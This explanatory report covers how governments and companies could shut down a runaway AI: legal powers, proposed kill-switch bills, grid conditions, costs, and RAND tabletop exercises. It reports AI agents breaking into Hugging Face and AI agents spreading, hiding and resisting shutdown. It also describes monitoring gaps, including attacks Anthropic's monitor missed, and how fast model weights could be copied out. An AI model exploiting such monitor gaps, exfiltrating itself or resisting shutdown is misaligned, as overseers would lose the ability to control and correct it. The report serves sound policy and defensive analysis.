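A $1 billion shutdown to prevent a $1 trillion disaster makes sense if the disaster's probability is above 0.1%, but a $100 billion shutdown makes sense only if it is above 10%. Preparations that make a shutdown cheaper therefore let people act on weaker evidence, which usually means acting earlier.

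Gruetzemacher also hopes that good preparations would deter an AI from trying to take control, though they might only lead it to hide for longer. The paper doesn't cover how to detect such an AI and has little on how countries would coordinate, though detection and coordination may be the hardest parts.

### Starting at the grid connection

Some AI safety writers propose using the electricity supply to monitor AI and control its pace. A large data centre needs a utility's permission to connect, so the utility could ask what the site will run, who its main customers are and how the operator would stop it in an emergency. An independent body would check the answers, since grid engineers can't judge AI models. Companies that met the conditions would get power sooner, and governments could slow the others by withholding extra capacity.

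Utilities already treat some computing differently because of its purpose. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's electricity company, has a special category for cryptocurrency mines that draw at least 50 kilowatts, about as much as five older eight-chip AI servers. It can make these customers cut their use to 5% of their recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Singapore awards new data-centre capacity by competition and favours projects with greener power.

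These conditions would work best on companies planning enormous training runs. Officials would also know in advance whether a hospital's records were in the same building as a dangerous model. But a utility can't tell from a site's power use what the chips are computing. A company with its own gas plant could avoid the conditions unless the law also covered private power, and the conditions wouldn't apply to gaming computers, which people can plug in without permission.

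### Who may give the order

In the United States, the president's broadest power is over communications. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. For wireless networks, proclaiming a disaster or other national emergency is enough. The president doesn't have to warn Congress first, as Jessica Rosenworcel, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, explained in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*.

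A Senate committee concluded in 2010 that the section lets a president shut down a network, according to Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*. *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary from the Office of Rep. Eshoo, says that a president could order internet providers to shut down indefinitely, but that none has used these powers in modern history.

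The law is an awkward fit for an AI emergency, because the president would have to call a runaway program a threat of war to close the fibre networks that data centres depend on. That might not be much of an obstacle, since the Act doesn't define war or national emergency in a way that would restrain a president, as JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out.

Federal powers over electricity are narrower. Under a 2015 law, the energy secretary can issue orders to protect the grid from a cyberattack once the president has declared an emergency. The law might cover an AI that was attacking the grid, but probably not one that was only drawing power from it. Colgan and colleagues found no lawful way for officials to cut an AI's electricity at short notice.

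The government has used export controls on AI models themselves, as when it made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that this showed the government has enormous power but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

Congress has considered such rules but not passed any. In September the Senate blocked a bill from Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to include a way for people to shut their systems down, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Another bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is still pending. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it passed before the next Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries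 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Lieu and Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and cut off users. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after an incident and after consulting two other officials. An incident could be ten deaths or $100 million of damage from behaviour nobody intended. It could also be an AI interfering with a shutdown command or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, so the secretary could act before anyone died. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, and inspectors would check that it had obeyed.

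The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model and offer it to others, so it wouldn't apply to a person running an open-weight model at home. The fine for disobeying an order is at most $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from the model might lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying, though the government could also take it to court.

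Britain's laws give ministers broader powers, though no government has tried to use them against an AI. Under the Communications Act 2003, ministers can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend a network to protect public safety or national security. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations to protect communications or energy supplies, and these can allow property to be seized or destroyed. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30.

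Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order companies to withdraw general-purpose AI models from the EU market (The Next Web, 2026). Such an order would stop a company from offering the model to Europeans, but servers elsewhere could keep running it.

Even where governments have these powers, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

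### What companies have set up

No American law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, as a supporter of Rep. Lieu's bill notes in his office's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. Companies currently decide for themselves what to build.

OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and, where possible, its reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, which are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30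 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Before it existed, staff could let a test continue despite an alarm, as they did on 27 June. Scribner reports that OpenAI thinks its new system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. The company also paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

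The two half-hours add up to an hour, which may be too long if a model is trying to copy itself. The 377-gigabyte weights of GLM-5.2, the large Chinese model described earlier, could leave a data centre within the hour over any connection faster than

377 gigabytes × 8 bits ÷ 3,600 seconds = 0.84 gigabits a second

and most large data centres have far faster connections than that. If a company limited the outgoing traffic from its test servers to 0.1 gigabits a second, copying the weights would take more than eight hours. That would still leave room for about 30,000 text conversations at once, plenty for a test but too few for a popular chatbot.

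OpenAI has told two members of Congress that it is building automatic shutdowns and eventually aims to stop severe problems without waiting for a person. Salesforce already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that takes away the passwords and other credentials an agent needs. It can stop a single request or all of a company's agents.

A shutdown procedure is useless if nobody notices the problem. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. An AI that happened to choose one of the undetected methods could therefore repeat it without setting off an alarm.

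### What happened in two exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Participants played senior officials who had to advise the president in a two-hour meeting.

At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learn that AI agents were responsible and have spread around the world. The agents have begun to take over factories, and no one knows their goals.

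Participants first argued about who was responsible, because nearly all of their response depended on the answer. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if it was China, but to seek China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres, strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

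Once participants knew they were dealing with an AI, those in all four runs wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic weapons. They didn't know which equipment was most vulnerable, what they could safely unplug or whether a large shutdown was possible. They wanted backup systems and a response plan written in advance, and in one run they also asked for a communication channel the AI couldn't have compromised. Some thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment people needed.

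RAND wrote the week's delay and the AI's spread into the scenario, so the exercise can't show how fast a real government would respond. It is better evidence of what experienced people find they lack when they have to decide.

In another exercise, held in Washington, an AI went rogue in an obvious way, and the players agreed to unplug all the servers internationally and did so. This took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so they had lost. They had also switched off the other AIs that might have helped them find it.

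This result depended on what the players thought a hidden superintelligence could do, which nobody has been able to test. The delay is easier to believe, because OpenAI needed ten days to find the last running version of its model on its own computers.

### Why people might not press the button

People may also put off a shutdown even when they have the authority to order it. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares the decision to well-known emergencies. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and all seven astronauts died. The mayor of New Orleans didn't order everyone to leave until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people didn't get out.

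In both cases, acting early would have had an obvious downside and no visible benefit. If NASA had postponed the launch, no explosion would have proved the warnings right. Someone who shuts down an AI will likewise face angry customers and shareholders, while the people who may have escaped a disaster won't know it. Putting off the shutdown decision a little longer can seem reasonable each time, until people have to make it in a hurry.

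The essay's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. A reader objected that the board failed because it never gave a convincing reason, and that people would accept a shutdown if they were given a good one. That is plausible if the AI has already done something terrible, but a shutdown would be easiest at the point when there will be least evidence that it is needed.

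It may also be hard to identify everything that has to be turned off. Turning off GPT-4 in 2023 would have meant turning off dozens of separate systems, some of which belonged to Microsoft. A shutdown can also be undone by accident, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 for posting offensive messages and mistakenly turned it back on a week later.

The essay recommends giving the shutdown decision to an independent official, like the safety officer who can destroy a rocket that goes off course. That officer has clear criteria and doesn't work for the people who want the launch to succeed. It also recommends rehearsing the shutdown and keeping any AI that might need to be shut down out of critical systems.

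### What a shutdown costs

Blackouts show how much harm turning off the power would do. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity in August 2003, some of them for several days. The official investigation put American losses at $4 billion to $10 billion. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell of Yale University later estimated that New York City had about 90 more deaths than normal.

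The Texas power cuts of February 2021 did more harm because they came in freezing weather. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from cold, while a BuzzFeed News analysis of excess deaths put the number at about 700. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated losses of $80 billion to $130 billion. Some of these deaths and losses would have happened even with the power on.

These cases give very rough figures for a national blackout lasting one to three days. New York had about 11 deaths per million people, and Texas had 8 to 24. At those rates, a blackout across the United States would kill roughly 3,000 to 8,000 people. If losses per person matched those of 2003, it would cost about $60 billion to $150 billion in today's money. The true toll would probably be higher, because no neighbouring region could send help.

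Estimates for internet shutdowns are lower but less believable. In 2016 the consulting firm Deloitte put the cost for a highly connected country at $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For the United States, that is about $800 million a day, or 1% of daily economic output. This seems too low, because much of the rest of the economy depends on card payments, online orders or cloud software. The Iranian minister's estimate, mentioned earlier, is about $4 million a day for every 10 million people, but Iran is poorer and kept some domestic services running.

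Turning off only the world's AI chips might cost surprisingly little by comparison. If they have the computing power of 40 million H100s and each H100 rents for $2 an hour, their rental value is

40,000,000 × $2 × 24 = $1.9 billion a day

Customers would lose more than this, since they rent chips only when they expect the work to be worth more than the rent. The losses will grow as people depend on AI for more of their work. Even so, a day without AI would probably cost far less than a day without electricity.

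| What people turn off | What it would stop | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| One company's models | Every copy on servers the company controls | Lost work for customers, though many could switch to another company |
| One country's AI chips in data centres | Most AI in that country, but not home computers or copies abroad | Part of the $1.9 billion a day, plus customers' losses |
| All of one country's data centres | The same AI, along with payments, medical records and most online services | Probably close to the cost of an internet shutdown |
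| One country's internet | Contact between copies, but not the copies themselves | For the United States, probably well over $1 billion a day |
| One country's power grid | Home computers at once and most data centres within days | For the United States, perhaps $60 billion to $150 billion and thousands of deaths |

Turning off only AI chips would cost less than turning off whole data centres, which is a strong reason to prepare. Officials can limit a shutdown to the chips only if they know which buildings hold them and can turn them off separately. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, even though most of their computers kept working.

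In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, CNN and others within about a week. The aviation outage led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, according to the Associated Press. On 17 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said investigators had found no sign of the attack many people suspected, Giella reports. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, called the outages mostly harmless but warned that a later one could be a disaster.

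The outages suggest that people can cope with losing several important services for a short time. They also show how hard it is to tell an attack from a coincidence. Officials with a national kill switch would have faced pressure to use it that week, although there was no attack to stop.

### Attacks on the switch, and abuse of it

A system that can turn off important computers is an obvious target for attackers. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes the objection in its title. In 2017 hackers put malicious software into the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The software could have stopped the system from working in an accident, but the system detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the attack.

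Gruetzemacher's rule that a broken circuit breaker should leave a system disconnected would have the same advantage, but it would also let anyone who can break the switch cause a shutdown. That risk is tolerable for one test cluster, but if a single switch controlled every AI chip in the country, a hostile state might find it easier to trigger a false shutdown than to attack the data centres. Separate switches for each site would limit the damage, as would a manual restart that required two people.

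Governments can also misuse these powers. Part of section 706 lets a president give some communications priority over others. Reissman's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications* explains that this power could favour some online channels at the expense of others. A president might slow the data centres behind websites that criticised the government, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, and companies that obeyed would have legal immunity. Participants in two of RAND's exercises also worried about civil rights when they discussed putting shutdown switches in many kinds of products.

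Bill Gates thinks talk of kill switches is premature because AIs can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he would rather have compulsory monitoring. But monitoring and shutdown work best together, and waiting until an AI can resist would mean building the switch when it was least likely to work.

Lawmakers have proposed safeguards. A bill from Anna Eshoo, then a member of Congress, would have allowed a president to use section 706 only against an imminent and specific threat and by the least restrictive means. According to the Office of Rep. Eshoo, the president would have had to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours of acting. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to court, but it would have to keep the model off in the meantime. Shutting the model down before hearing the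 appeal seems right in an emergency, since a company can restart a model it turned off by mistake but may not be able to recall one that has escaped.
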